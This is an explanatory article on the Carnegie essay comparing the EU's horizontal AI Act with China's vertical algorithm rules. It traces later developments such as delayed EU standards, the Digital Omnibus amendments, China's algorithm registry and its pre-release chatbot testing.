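# "Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance": the Carnegie essay comparing EU and Chinese AI regulation

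## The essay's question: one broad AI law or many narrow ones

*Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* is a short essay by Matt O'Shaughnessy and Matt Sheehan on how governments should design rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published it on 14 February 2023 through its Technology and International Affairs Program. The two experiments are the European Union's AI Act, a single law covering nearly every use of AI, and a series of Chinese regulations, each aimed at a particular kind of algorithm. Sheehan was then a Carnegie fellow who researched AI in China, according to The Wire China's *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023). He is now a senior fellow in Carnegie's Asia Program, according to aiproem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*.

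O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan compared the designs of the EU and Chinese rules because the rules were too new to show much in practice. The EU law was still a draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed it in 2021, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) dates its enactment to 2024. China's rule on recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a news or video feed, had been in force for just under a year. Its rule on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for algorithms that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, was five weeks old. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) gives its effective date as 10 January 2023. The essay reports no enforcement record, compliance costs or measured effects.

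"Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance" argues that a broad AI law and a collection of narrow ones each need elements of the other, because neither works by itself. It argues that the right mix depends on a country's institutions, especially how readily its legislature can act and how capable and well coordinated its regulators are.

### What "horizontal" and "vertical" mean

In the Carnegie Endowment essay, horizontal regulation is one comprehensive law that covers the many effects AI can have. Vertical regulation is a set of separate rules, each written for a different application or type of AI. A horizontal law applies the same remedy for a problem, such as opacity, error, or lack of accountability, across applications as different as hiring, news feeds, and medical diagnosis. A vertical rule addresses the problems that arise in one application or type of AI.

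According to "Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance", neither regime is purely horizontal or vertical, though the EU's AI Act "leans horizontal" and China's algorithm rules "incline vertically".

The second definition covers both applications and types of AI, and later disagreements tend to arise from the difference between them. An application is what a system is for, such as screening job candidates. A type of AI is what a system does technically, such as generating video. One type can serve hundreds of applications in dozens of industries, so a rule for only one type may still have a very wide reach.

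### One algorithm under both designs

Take a food delivery platform whose algorithm decides which rider gets which order, how long the trip should take and what it pays.

China's recommendation rule covers this system directly. Article 2, in the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, includes dispatching and decision-making algorithms among the techniques in scope. Article 20 applies specifically to platforms that dispatch work, which must protect workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays, and must "establish and perfect" the algorithms that govern the work. China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* states more clearly that those algorithms decide the allocation of orders, pay, working hours, rewards and penalties. According to Sheehan (2023),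 *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, officials began the regulation out of concern over news feeds and later added labour protections in response to public outcry about dangerous conditions for delivery workers.

Article 20 is direct, but it sets no maximum shift, minimum delivery time or formula for pay. It also sets no fine. Article 31 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of certain other articles, while Article 32 leaves breaches of Article 20 to whatever other laws and regulations provide.

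More specific demands came in a later campaign. In November 2024, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and several other authorities urged platforms to inspect their algorithms and correct any that exploit delivery workers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024). The authorities said they would act against the squeezing of delivery times. iChongqing's *Chinese Authorities Tackle Algorithmic Exploitation of Delivery Workers* (2024) reported that platforms had to disclose how they estimate times and plan routes, and to answer riders' appeals promptly when an accident or bad weather caused the delay. These official announcements are evidence of what regulators asked for, but not of what happened to riders' hours. The authorities evidently thought they needed a campaign more than two and a half years after Article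 20 took effect, which suggests that the article alone had not solved the problem.

The AI Act has no article on delivery riders, but it covers the same algorithm through a general category. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, for which the Act permits a system only if it meets set requirements before and after it reaches the market. Point 4 covers employment, including systems that allocate tasks "based on individuals’ behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" (quoted in *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray). *Recital 57* extends the category beyond employees to people who provide services through platforms, so it includes self-employed riders.

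Whether a system is high-risk then depends on which factors the algorithm uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation that May, give examples. A system that assigns work by proximity to the delivery location is generally not high-risk. One that withholds delivery slots from riders who turn down too many orders or respond slowly is high-risk, because it makes work depend on behaviour. A tool that only suggests busy areas, and that riders can ignore without penalty, is not high-risk.

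So two dispatch systems that impose the same punishing delivery times can fall into different legal classes. The gap is smaller in practice than on paper, because a platform that also rates riders on deliveries per hour counts as high-risk under the same point's words on monitoring and evaluating workers. The duties for high-risk systems are mostly about the system itself. Hadfield and Clark list risk management, adequate data, documentation, accuracy, security and human oversight, none of which entitles a rider to a rest break. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported.

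The EU also has a rule that looks much more like China's. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies only to labour platforms. It requires them to tell workers about automated monitoring and decision-making and to provide human review of decisions such as account suspensions. By the essay's definition this is vertical regulation, and it exists alongside the horizontal AI Act. Comparing Europe and China on riders using only the AI Act would leave out the most relevant European law.

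### Where the labels slip

In a July 2023 paper, five months after the essay, Sheehan called China's regulations only "relatively" vertical and conceded that their "baskets of applications are relatively large". His example was the recommendation rule, which covers uses from social media feeds to estimating the waiting time for a meal. Besides feeds and delivery riders, the rule has articles on price discrimination, children, elderly users, news licences and unfair competition, so one could fairly call it a small horizontal law for online platforms.

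Other writers disagree about China's approach. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, write that China has favoured a "sector-specific" approach, with laws tailored to particular uses. Hadfield and Clark write that China's regulations, like the AI Act, set requirements for how algorithms are built and how they behave "regardless of sector". If Hadfield and Clark are right, the essay is wrong to treat China as the example of narrow regulation.

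I think the conflict is mostly about what one counts.

A deep synthesis rule crosses sectors because it applies to any bank, film studio or newspaper that offers the public a tool for generating video. It is also narrow by type of AI, because it covers only the AI in those businesses that generates content. Hadfield and Clark note that the rules began with specific problems and come from sectoral regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator. The essay's label "vertical" is accurate if it means narrow by type of algorithm, but not if it means one rule per industry.

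Despite these objections, the terms "horizontal" and "vertical" are still in use. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) classes the EU as horizontal and China as vertical "but going horizontal". In a July 2026 interview by Sandvall, Pomortseva and Kämpe (2026), Abram contrasted China's targeted rules with the EU's approach and noted that people sometimes call China's rules vertical. A recent comparison from VU Amsterdam also uses the word "vertical".

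The European label, "horizontal", is also imperfect, because the law's heavy duties depend largely on a list of specific applications. Annex III names eight broad areas, but only the uses listed under each area count as high-risk, and the European Commission describes that list as exhaustive. Most AI systems, even within those areas, are not subject to the heavy duties.

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan observe that China's recommendation rule requires platforms to avoid price discrimination and overwork, while its deep synthesis rule requires consent from people whose face or voice a user manipulates. They argue that such requirements would not make sense for the applications that a horizontal regulation would cover. This is true in the sense that a duty to get consent before altering someone's face has no meaning for a credit-scoring system. But a broad law can include requirements that apply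 only to some applications, as the AI Act does. Article 50 requires disclosure of synthetic audio, images and video, including deepfakes, and has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had a deepfake disclosure duty, so this counterexample was available when O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan wrote the essay.

The July 2026 amendment added a ban on using AI to generate intimate material without consent, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among the new prohibited practices. The horizontal law therefore contains a rule about one application that is based on consent. This makes it harder to defend the essay by arguing that Article 50 is beside the point because it requires disclosure rather than consent.

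### Models with no single application

Neither label fits general-purpose AI models well. The AI Act, in a definition quoted by Chun and colleagues, describes these models as having "significant generality" and being able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A large language model can rank job applicants, draft a delivery schedule or write a fake news report. It may have done none of these when its developer releases it, so a vertical rule has no specific application to regulate.

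O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan do not discuss general-purpose models. The omission is understandable because they wrote only eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They treated generative AI as another name for deep synthesis, one item in a list of things to regulate. General-purpose models are a problem for horizontal regulation as well as vertical. The draft AI Act sorted systems by what they were for, and the Commission's 2026 guidelines still use intended purpose to decide whether a system falls under Annex III. A model with no particular purpose fits that test badly.

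The EU and China both had to adjust their designs. EU negotiators added separate rules for one type of AI, general-purpose models, to their horizontal law. Chun and colleagues call these rules a "parallel governance track". China had finished its deep synthesis rule five days before ChatGPT appeared, and on paper the rule covered most generative AI. Sheehan reports that CAC officials still judged it insufficient. They had designed it for deepfakes, and a label that works on a doctored video is less useful for chatbot text or for a technology with increasingly general uses. So they drafted another regulation for almost the same set of applications, which gave China's vertical series a rule for a technology that every industry might use.

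Horizontal and vertical are therefore two ends of a scale rather than two kinds of law. There is also more than one scale, because a rule can cover many sectors but a narrow range of technology, or be broad overall but narrow in its individual clauses. The terms still help explain what a government has to do when a worrying new application appears. Under the AI Act, the duties already exist, and the Commission can, if certain conditions hold, add the application to Annex III through a delegated act, which changes the list without reopening the whole law. Chinese regulators write a new rule, or extend an old one, with duties designed for the problem. Developers in Europe can so know in advance what a high-risk classification will require of them, though the requirements may have little to do with the particular harm. A Chinese rule can cover a specific concern such as delivery riders' pay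 and rest, but only after regulators have recognized the need to include it.

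## The EU: a broad law that leaves its details to standards

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to address subjects including risk management, data quality and accuracy. It mostly leaves European standards bodies to decide how well a system must perform on each. By late 2026, those bodies had completed only one standard with legal effect under the Act.

### The four tiers

The Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and the scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. A system can count as high-risk because it serves a purpose on the Annex III list, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a surgical robot. Chatbots are subject to a lighter requirement to make clear to people that they are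 dealing with a machine. Most other uses fall in the lowest tier, where any measures are voluntary.

The Carnegie Endowment essay described the same four tiers in 2023, but the final Act classifies one of its examples differently. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan listed emotion detection, along with chatbots, as a limited-risk use that required only transparency. That was broadly right about the draft, which treated emotion detection as high-risk only when police or border authorities used it. The final Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and generally classes it as high-risk elsewhere. For example, the draft would have let a call centre use software to read its agents' moods from their voices as long as it told them, but the final Act prohibits this.

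The other large change is a new chapter on general-purpose AI models, alongside the four tiers. Developers must document their models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate their safety and report incidents. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter has applied since August 2025.

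### One duty, followed down the chain

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no number or test, and could hardly do so for every application. An error rate that is acceptable in a CV sorter might be intolerable in a tool that reads medical scans. Even a CV sorter can be measured in several ways, such as how many good candidates it rejects and whether it rejects more women than men.

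Broad duties of this kind are called essential requirements, and EU product law has relied on them since 1985. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how standards supply the details. The Commission first sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials then check each finished text against the law and, if it passes, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The text becomes a harmonised standard only when it is cited there, and firms that follow it are then presumed to comply. Firms may ignore the standard, but then they have to show in another way that their systems' accuracy is "appropriate".

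For most Annex III uses, the provider itself assesses the system's compliance before putting it on sale. National authorities can investigate afterwards, order corrections or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches.

Work on the accuracy standard is still at an early stage. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to join the drafting, lists accuracy as the sixth item in the Commission's request. In May 2025 the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards institute. On 4 August 2026 DIN registered accuracy as a separate project, Part 4. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the new part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, "not specific to any particular sector".

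In the Carnegie essay, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan expected standards bodies to do the "heavy lifting" of setting specific compliance thresholds. A standard for all sectors can specify how a provider should choose a metric, run a test and report the result, but it probably can't set an acceptable error rate for a CV sorter. The provider will still have to choose one, and a regulator or court may judge that choice later. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, however, calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the level of technical detail was one of the main problems they found.

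### What the design is supposed to achieve

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan argue that the EU design is predictable but leaves room to adapt. Businesses know the tiers and the tools in advance, and regulators can place new uses of AI in an existing tier. Because the essential requirements are loosely worded, a bank and a hospital can comply in different ways, and both can change their methods as the technology changes. Their argument also relied on supporting measures, including new liability rules and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test systems under a regulator's supervision. The Commission has since withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive, and member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

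The argument depends heavily on the standards. A requirement of "appropriate accuracy" is flexible from the day the law passes, but it becomes predictable only once a standard defines what counts as appropriate. Until then, firms have to guess how to meet it.

The rules for general-purpose models also depend on standards. The Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated that month. Developers can instead use a code of practice, which the Commission presents as a comparable tool, but the code does not give them a presumption of compliance.

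### Late standards

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then the August 2025 one that the Commission set when it revised the request in June 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. According to a summary by the Longterm Wiki, it lets them publish a draft directly after a favourable vote at the enquiry stage, which is when national members comment on the draft. They aimed to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

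On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited one standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That month, the European Parliament's researchers described the rest as still under development. The drafts on risk management (CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) had gone out for enquiry only in May.

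The number of published standards overstates the committee's progress. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, counts 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development, but the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The one harmonised standard covers a provider's internal procedures. A firm can now use it to organise its compliance work, but there is still no harmonised standard for how accurate or robust its product should be.

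The first deadline was optimistic. The Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), and it had given CEN and CENELEC less than two. In October 2026 it proposed a new standardisation regulation that it expects to cut the average to four years. The regulation would set clearer deadlines, let firms use interim documents while a full standard is being prepared, and clarify when the Commission may fall back on "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself.

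The AI Act already allows common specifications. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had no plans to write any, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new regulation, so it may come too late to help with the first set of AI standards.

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan expected courts, regulators and standards bodies to spend years clarifying the Act, but they treated that as how the system works and did not list delay among its risks.

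### Who writes them

"Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance" warns of industry capture. It says that industry has historically driven standard-setting, and that the law itself becomes weak if industry-dominated bodies set weak standards. Capture is a separate problem from delay, because firms could capture a standard that arrives on time, and a standard may be late because its drafters are resisting pressure to weaken it.

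Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, believes capture is under way. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for. The European Commission (2025) had told the group in January that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts.

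The Commission also cited a questionnaire, launched inside JTC 21 in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results are on a platform closed to the public and the membership list omits professional affiliations. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and disclosure of those clients is one of the complaint's demands. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, which a charity often can't afford to do.

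The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, is better evidence against capture. Industry would have found it convenient to reuse the standard, but the Commission examined it and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because its concept of risk was too different from the Act's. Interest groups also lead some of the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness.

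The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. But she also called for more openness, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which the European Ombudsman published two days later.

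In April she had written to the Commission's president about the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission held that such papers are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Capture remains a plausible risk, but nobody has shown that it has happened. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision, so it doesn't settle whether companies have weakened any particular draft, and outsiders can't settle that while the minutes stay closed.

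Attempts to fix the delay could reduce or increase this risk. Faster drafting gives small organisations less time to read and respond, but the Commission reports that the length and cost of the process are among the main obstacles for them. The Commission's October proposal would strengthen the standards bodies' duties on participation and transparency. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation of small firms.

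### Amending the law

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warned that a "static horizontal regulation" was unlikely to hold up, and that legislators would need to be able to amend it. The EU has since amended its AI Act. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

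The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mainly postponed those duties. It moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the old dates would have raised costs without justification. The stated aim was to ease compliance without lowering the level of protection.

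Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. She is largely right about the high-risk requirements. They remain in place for most systems, and because the new dates are fixed, they will apply in December 2027 whether or not the accuracy standard exists. If it doesn't, the legislators will face the same choice again.

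Other parts of the package are more than cosmetic. It adds a ban on non-consensual intimate material, aimed at "nudifier" tools, which covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, and another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable safeguards against them. The ban also shows a limit to the essay's claim that regulators can add new uses to existing tiers. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by itself, but a new prohibition needs a vote of the legislature.

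The Omnibus also took machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation by August 2028, a move to "a sectoral approach", in the words of the recitals. For other regulated products, the Commission can lift particular duties where sector law already gives equal protection. So the first major revision of the horizontal law made part of it more vertical, which fits the essay's view that a broad law needs narrower rules to support it.

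### Who will enforce it

The essay also warned that national regulators might interpret the law differently and vary in how well they could enforce it. Differences in interpretation can't yet be observed for high-risk systems, because the duties don't apply yet. There are already signs of differences in enforcement capacity. The Act's governance chapter took effect in August 2025, but almost a year later a recital by EU legislators still cited the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponement. The recital doesn't name the countries concerned, so it is evidence of general unreadiness but can't be used to rank member states.

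O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan hoped that a central AI Office might make up for weak national regulators. The Office now exists within the Commission, and the Omnibus enlarged its role. With some exceptions, it alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its corporate group. The Commission also gained authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. If asked by a national authority to act on a system it supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

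This should reduce uneven enforcement for the largest companies' products. It does little for a CV-sorting tool from an ordinary software firm, which the national authority still supervises. The Office's capacity is also uncertain. A recital says the Commission should give it adequate money, equipment and permanent expert staff, but recitals are not legally binding, and this one is explicitly subject to the EU's budget procedure.

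### Does the law stifle innovation?

Business groups were already making this objection in 2023, and the essay reported it without answering it. The best evidence for it now comes from the EU's own legislators, who acknowledged in the Omnibus that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". They also relaxed a duty on firms to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because it burdened small companies.

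Those admissions are about cost, though, and a firm can bear a cost and still launch its product. The legislators also traced much of the burden to missing standards and authorities, which is as much a reason to finish the system as to loosen it. The requirements that Raposo finds excessive have not yet applied to anyone, so while they may have discouraged firms that were planning ahead, the cost of complying with them can't explain the state of European AI in 2026.

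A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply can generally go on selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Firms therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning them. This incentive has had less attention, but it could slow improvement in the systems that the Act treats as most dangerous, and it will make the law's effect on innovation harder to measure.

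## China: narrow rules that share common tools

The CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect the following March. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. The difference in speed is partly due to legal rank. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* explains that the Chinese rules rank below national laws, and that ministries and agencies can issue them without a vote in the legislature.

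### The two rules in the essay

Sheehan traces the recommendation rule to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps. The apps' algorithms chose what people read, and the party saw this as a threat to its control of the public agenda. Much of the rule is therefore about content. In Toner and colleagues' translation, platforms must "vigorously disseminate positive energy" and promote material that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of hot search terms. The rule also gives users the right to switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags platforms attach to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

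Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a blander replacement for "deepfakes", according to Sheehan. China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require providers to verify users' real identities, label content that might mislead the public, and act against rumours spread with their tools. They also require app stores to check that a service has completed its security assessment and filing.

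The rule's consent requirement is weaker than the essay suggests. Article 14 only requires providers to prompt users to notify anyone whose face or voice they are editing and get that person's consent. A face-swapping app could probably comply by showing its users a message.

### The algorithm registry

The essay's main example of a horizontal tool, one that several vertical rules can share, is the algorithm registry. Providers of certain algorithms must file information about them in this government database. The recommendation rule created the registry, and the deep synthesis rule reused it. Providers must file if their services have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". Neither rule defines those phrases, and in practice authorities apply them to all public-facing AI services.

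Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used the registry's user manual to work out what companies tell the state. A company must name each dataset it used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or self-built, and give its source. It must say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It must also upload a security self-assessment, though the manual does not show what the assessment has to contain. Companies do not appear to hand over the algorithms or their code, though some observers had thought they did.

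The public sees far less. In August 2022 the CAC released its first thirty filings, most of them one page long. Weibo's filing for its "hot search" list described an algorithm that adds up search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remarked that an outsider could have more or less guessed this. The CAC still publishes filings in batches of Word documents that can't be searched together.

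The filings are more informative together than individually. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, the registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and about 87% of the entries concerned generative AI. Regulators and outside researchers can use such figures to see which companies are active and how fast the field is growing.

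O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan suggested that the registry might come to collect either different information about different kinds of algorithm or the same baseline from everyone. It now does some of each. All companies supply the same basic details, but the CAC has separate self-assessment templates for seven categories of algorithm. The template for recommendation systems focuses on issues such as bias and manipulation, while the one for generative systems focuses on national security and misinformation. This is good evidence for the essay's claim that one tool can serve several narrow rules.

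### From deepfakes to chatbots

Sheehan calls the Chinese approach iterative as well as vertical, meaning that regulators issue new rules to repair or extend ones that prove inadequate. The deep synthesis rule needed repair almost immediately because it fit chatbots poorly and covered only services provided through the internet, which left out generative AI that runs offline. The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version in July.

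The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) borrow heavily from the two older rules. Providers must use the existing registry (Article 17) and label images and video as the deep synthesis rule requires (Article 12). Most of the new provisions concern training data, which must come from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property rights.

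The draft had been much stricter. It required both training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", which developers could not guarantee because chatbots sometimes invent facts. Chinese companies and scholars debated the draft in public, and the final rule requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the draft required a security assessment before any public launch, whereas the final rule requires one only for services that could affect public opinion or mobilise people.

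Later rules follow the same pattern. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued labelling rules, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, whose first article cites the recommendation and deep synthesis rules as part of their legal basis. In April 2026, the University of Cologne reports, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. An earlier draft again required registration. By June 2026 China had more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

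### Testing before release

On paper, the registry is for reporting algorithms already in use. Article 24 of the recommendation rule gives companies ten working days after launch to file. Under Article 25, officials must accept a filing within thirty working days if the documents are complete.

For chatbots, regulators turned this into something closer to a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a post by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. A company first makes the ordinary filing, which is largely a formality. If its product is generative and open to the public, it then faces a second, much harder procedure. It gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts so that testers can question the model before release. If the CAC is unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model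 and tries again. No company formally fails, but the repeated testing can last a long time. By August 2024, 190 models had got through.

A technical document of March 2024 first spelled out what the security assessment covers, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Developers must also reject any data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The model must answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

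According to Sheehan, testers ask the model thousands of questions on subjects from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and it must give "correct" answers to 90% of them. "Correct" means free of the listed risks. A separate clause in the standard tells developers to improve accuracy but sets no percentage, so China's narrow approach gives no more of a numerical target for accuracy than the EU's broad one.

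Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are listed among the standard's drafters, alongside universities and state bodies. The essay warned of industry capture in horizontal laws that delegate their details, and China's vertical rules also delegate details. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

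O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan argued that some Chinese requirements are so vague that they shift power from companies to regulators. The testing regime supports their argument, because officials built it on an undefined phrase about public opinion and a duty to file after launch, and its hands-on stage has no explicit legal basis.

Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, disputes that the regime is strict. She argues that the generative AI rule offers "little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly serves as a pro-growth signal to the industry. Bit Wise quotes her as saying that lawyers had seen many firms merely register their security assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence. Bit Wise's own interviews support her on ordinary algorithms but suggest that public chatbots face real gatekeeping. Her argument is mostly compatible with the essay's claim about regulators' power,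 since officials with wide discretion can use it leniently. But the essay overstates that power when it says regulators can force "any changes" they wish on companies. In 2023 the CAC changed its own rule instead, dropping its demand for true and accurate output.

### Censorship and structure

Sheehan argued in July 2023 that countries can disagree about a rule's content and still learn from its structure, and that a disclosure requirement or a testing procedure can serve democratic oversight as well as censorship. He was replying to critics who say that China's rules exist to control speech and so democracies can learn nothing from them. He and O'Shaughnessy agreed with these critics that China would use the rules to tighten information controls.

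The reply works better for the registry's form than for its scope. Any government could ask companies to list their training datasets and adapt one template to several laws. But the criterion for who must file is influence over public opinion, so an employer's in-house tool for sorting CVs, which the EU treats as high-risk, would probably escape. A country that copied the structure would have to choose a different criterion, and would then be redesigning much of the system. The testing procedure is even harder to copy. Chinese officials can hold back a chatbot until its political answers satisfy them, and courts in many democracies would be unlikely to allow that.

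### What regulators learned

The essay predicted that regulators would learn from each narrow rule and apply the lessons to the next. At first they understood little of the technology. ByteDance staff explaining their algorithms to CAC officials "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language", according to a report that Sheehan and Du cite. By June 2026 Sheehan thought the regulators understood the technology much better. He credited years of meetings with companies, in which officials designed tests and reviewed the results. He also wrote that enforcement had become "far more streamlined and reasonable".

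Sheehan knows the subject well, but he co-wrote the essay whose expectation this confirms, and he offers no measure such as staff numbers or processing times. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* provides some independent support. It found that the category-specific templates reflect a sophisticated understanding of how algorithms differ. However, the study could not observe how officials check companies' submissions, and it expressed doubt that the authorities can fully verify them.

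One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the volume of filings and was considering requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. That would bring a Chinese vertical rule closer to the EU's risk tiers. Some lawyers said the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies. If so, some of the expertise may be building up outside the regulator.

### What the rules cost companies

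The essay's main warning about vertical regulation was that it could produce a patchwork of poorly thought-out rules that are expensive to comply with. Companies have run into several such problems. Some had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for business customers. Under the generative AI rule, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses. Procedures also changed, so a company could not rely on another firm's experience from three months earlier.

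Nobody has estimated the total cost of compliance, and the burden is uneven. About three-quarters of the organisations in the registry have filed only one algorithm, while Tencent has filed 33 and ByteDance 23. Some local governments pay companies to register, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

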